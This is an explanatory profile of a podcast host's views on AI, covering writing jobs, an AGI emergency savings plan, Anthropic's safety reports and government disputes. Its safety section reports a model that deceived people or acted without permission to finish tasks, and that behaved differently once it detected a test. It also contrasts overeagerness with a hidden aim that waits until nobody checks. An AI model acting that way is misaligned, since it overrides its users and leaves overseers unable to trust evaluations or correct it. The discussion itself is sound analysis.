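These claims are easy to confuse. To be better in every way that counts, AI would have to beat Kaput on everything a reader or editor cares about, such as clarity, argument, feeling and voice. It would be as good and faster if it only matched the quality of Kaput's writing and took less time. If an editor on deadline couldn't tell two writers' articles apart, but one writer took a day and the other a minute, the editor would call the faster writer better, though not the prose. Kaput may have been thinking along those lines. By saying AI would "probably" be better soon, Kaput also implied that it wasn't better yet.

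The weaker claim also covers less of a writer's job, because Kaput still supplies the ideas. Someone has to find the story, interview people, check what they say and decide what readers need to know. Kaput may have meant this when he added that writers weren't totally obsolete, though he said there was a lot of nuance and didn't go into it. His caveat is less reassuring for writers whose clients mainly want their own ideas put into words, the kind of work PR 20/20 once hired former journalists to do.

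It's hard to know how far to rely on Kaput's verdict, because on the podcast he named no model, read out no samples and mentioned no blind comparison. Someone could easily run one by giving Kaput and a chatbot the same notes, removing the names from their articles and asking readers which they prefer. Still, he knows the craft, and his verdict can't have been pleasant for him to give. His employer does sell AI training, which is easier to sell to people who believe that AI has caught up with professionals. Kaput said he had known for three years that this was coming but was still shaken when it came.

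An article based on the episode, SmarterX's *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do*, leaves the essay out. Kaput probably wrote the article, since it follows his usual pattern of a first-person introduction followed by Roetzer's views. It reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, felt "a little useless" after the company's coding tool suggested better features for an app than he had. Altman's company sells that tool, so his remark also promotes it. The article also retells the astronomer David Kipping's story about a meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a senior scientist said that AI could do roughly 90% of what he did. On the podcast, Roetzer had read out that the scientist wasn't sure of the figure and that it might be 60% or 99%, but the article omits this.

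It ends with the claim that copywriters, salespeople, human resources staff and professors will all face a Move 37 moment in their field, if they haven't already. That is much broader than one writer's claim about one skill. Kaput's own story would have been more useful to SmarterX's readers than Altman's, because many of them also write marketing material.

### A personal plan for AGI

Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* warned that nothing people do on a computer was safe in the medium term. Three days after describing the essay, Kaput said in episode 197 of The Artificial Intelligence Show that this was "roughly" what he was seeing, and that he was surprised people on X were treating it as a revelation. This is a much darker view of office work than he held in 2019, though "roughly" leaves it unclear how much of Shumer's timetable he accepts.

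Kaput then said he kept a document of his own, a "break glass in case of emergency" plan for the arrival of AGI. He called AGI "a very real thing" and thought people would eventually face serious disruption. The plan included reducing his "burn rate" and lengthening his "runway", start-up terms for how much money goes out each month and how long savings will last at that rate.

Someone with $30,000 saved who spends $5,000 a month can last six months without pay. Cutting spending to $4,000 a month makes the same savings last seven and a half months. If they make that cut a year before losing their job and save the difference, they will have $42,000, enough for ten and a half months.

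Kaput reasoned that people can't know what is coming or how it will affect them, so they need time and "optionality", the freedom to choose between several courses. A person with ten months' savings can retrain, or turn down a bad offer that someone with one month's savings would probably have to take. The plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on being right about AGI, since the savings will still be useful if AGI takes another 20 years.

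The advice has limits, and Kaput acknowledged one when he said that everyone was in a different position. People who spend all they earn on rent and food can't cut much. Savings also help more with a gap between jobs than with a lasting fall in pay across an occupation, which is closer to what Shumer was describing. The document may address this in steps that Kaput didn't describe.

In 2019 he advised marketers to prepare for AI by changing how they worked. He still teaches people to use it, but his recommending an emergency fund as well suggests he isn't sure that new skills will be enough. This is probably the clearest change in what he has said about work.

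His articles from the same weeks are less dramatic. In a SmarterX article published on 7 January, he argued that handing out AI tools and ordering staff to use them doesn't work, because people are often the barrier. On 18 February he wrote about research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI was making people work more, partly because it let them do several things at once. This is consistent with the emergency plan, since a worker could be busier this year and still lose their job in five years. Kaput doesn't seem to have put a figure or a date on job losses himself, and the numbers in his articles come from other people or from SmarterX's surveys.

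### Does it matter whether a model means harm?

Kaput also made his most pointed comments on safety in episode 197. He took Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to mean that the model behaved worryingly because it was trying to be helpful and finish its tasks. He asked whether the model's lack of harmful intent mattered if it still deceived people or acted without permission.

If an AI assistant deletes a company's records, the harm is the same whether it was hiding a plan or was too keen to finish the job. The difference matters for predicting what the assistant will do next. An overeager assistant will overstep on tasks where overstepping is tempting, and its developers can look for similar tasks and correct it. One with a hidden aim might behave well for months and wait until nobody was checking.

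Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low also covered less than Kaput's question. In the wording Roetzer read out, the company assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and left out deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic could therefore accept, without contradiction, that Claude sometimes misbehaves and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

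Kaput's follow-up question, which is harder to answer, was how anyone could know that the evaluations worked, given that the model changed its behaviour when it detected one. Anthropic can't observe a model's goals directly and has to infer them, largely from its behaviour. As a model gets better at recognising tests, its good behaviour in them becomes weaker evidence of its goals.

### Sixteen people at Anthropic

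Kaput had a different complaint about a staff survey, which the hosts discussed later. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the company's safety policy at the time, a model that could do this would face stricter requirements. Roetzer read out that Claude did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. In one test, Claude sped up computer code 427-fold. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, which it equated to 40 hours of work by a human expert.

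The company therefore relied mainly on the survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job within three months, even with better tools.

Kaput found this "terrifying to read". He said that people deceive themselves and others, so of course the researchers would say that AI couldn't do their job yet. One of the hosts, almost certainly Roetzer, then compared it to asking SmarterX's content creators whether the company still needed them. The uncorrected transcript attributes the comparison to Kaput, but the speaker addresses somebody as "Mike".

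The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, and the survey was small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random, none out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of its researchers disagreeing. But self-interest doesn't explain the answers very well. Anthropic asked about an entry-level job, which may not have been the job the respondents held. Half of them also said that the model had at least doubled their productivity, an odd thing to say if they were trying to protect their positions. And they gave reasons that outsiders could test, saying that Claude struggled to manage itself through week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs.

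Professionals do sometimes admit that AI has caught up with them at their own trade. Kaput had told listeners this about himself in the previous episode.

Anthropic shared some of his unease. In the passages Roetzer read, it called its assessments "more subjective than we would like" and said the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. It had promised to write sabotage reports partly to avoid depending on those judgements alone. That promise is a fair reply to the charge that the company was relying on 16 opinions, but it doesn't show whether the opinions were right.

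Kaput then suggested another motive for caution, though he said he didn't want to be a conspiracy theorist. He said that as soon as a lab announced that a model had reached the next of Anthropic's safety levels, the government would try to nationalise it. Roetzer added that Anthropic was raising $20 billion and planning to sell shares to the public, and could hardly tell investors that it might have to stop training.

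Anthropic had made a milder announcement of this kind before. Roetzer had explained earlier in the episode that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections of its third safety level as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them.

This counts against the idea that a company in Anthropic's position would always keep quiet, though the fourth level, which Kaput was discussing, would be more alarming to announce. It doesn't settle whether the 16 employees were right.

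### Military use and regulation

Kaput is more guarded when governments are involved. Episode 200 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, recorded on 2 March 2026, began with a discussion of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract and refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the final decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

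Kaput spent about five minutes setting out the events. When Roetzer asked for his thoughts, Kaput warned against a "black and white" reaction. He said autonomous weapons sounded "super scary", but the military was already developing them. He added that he wasn't trying to judge whether they were good or bad. He said mass surveillance perhaps sounded "a little different", but he didn't say how.

Kaput was right that autonomous weapons weren't new. Roetzer had just read out a report in The Atlantic that the US military had budgeted $13.4 billion for them in the 2026 fiscal year. But Kaput's point didn't address Anthropic's objection, which was that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons and might endanger civilians and American troops. The company had offered to help make the weapons more reliable.

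Kaput's restraint was partly the show's policy, since Roetzer had opened the discussion by saying that the hosts try to stay neutral on politics. Kaput spoke more freely about the people involved. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, had complained about billionaires and corporations holding power over the government. Kaput called Luckey an acolyte of the billionaire investor Peter Thiel and described his complaint as "a unique position". He also thought the government's threats amounted to an admission that it couldn't live without Claude. He said he agreed, joking that anyone who wanted to take the model away would have to "pry Claude from my cold dead hands". Listeners could reasonably bear that attachment in mind when he covers Anthropic's disputes.

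In June the US government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both offline. Officials were worried that users could jailbreak the models, or get round the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Kaput called the affair a "debacle" in episode 221 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, recorded on 22 June. He said that the administration wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5, and that most experts considered this impossible.

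Roetzer answered at length. He agreed that no lab could give such a guarantee, accused the administration of abandoning its earlier case against heavy regulation, and predicted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese open-source models within about 30 days. These are Roetzer's opinions, and Kaput's questions don't reveal whether he shares them. The government later restored access under strict new safeguards, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Are enterprises handing over their competitive edge to frontier AI labs?*

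The Artificial Intelligence Show covered these subjects often that autumn. Its September and October episodes discussed an agreement between AI labs to slow down, the dismissal of safety researchers at OpenAI, and new data suggesting that AI might be creating jobs. The episode summaries describe what "Paul Roetzer and Mike Kaput" discuss without separating their opinions, so they don't show whether the jobs data changed Kaput's mind.

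Kaput does not seem to have published an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or a set of policies he wants governments to adopt. His emergency plan deals with disruption to his own work and income. He has mostly asked questions about the larger dangers, and has been more willing to doubt a company's evidence than to say what the company or the government should do instead.
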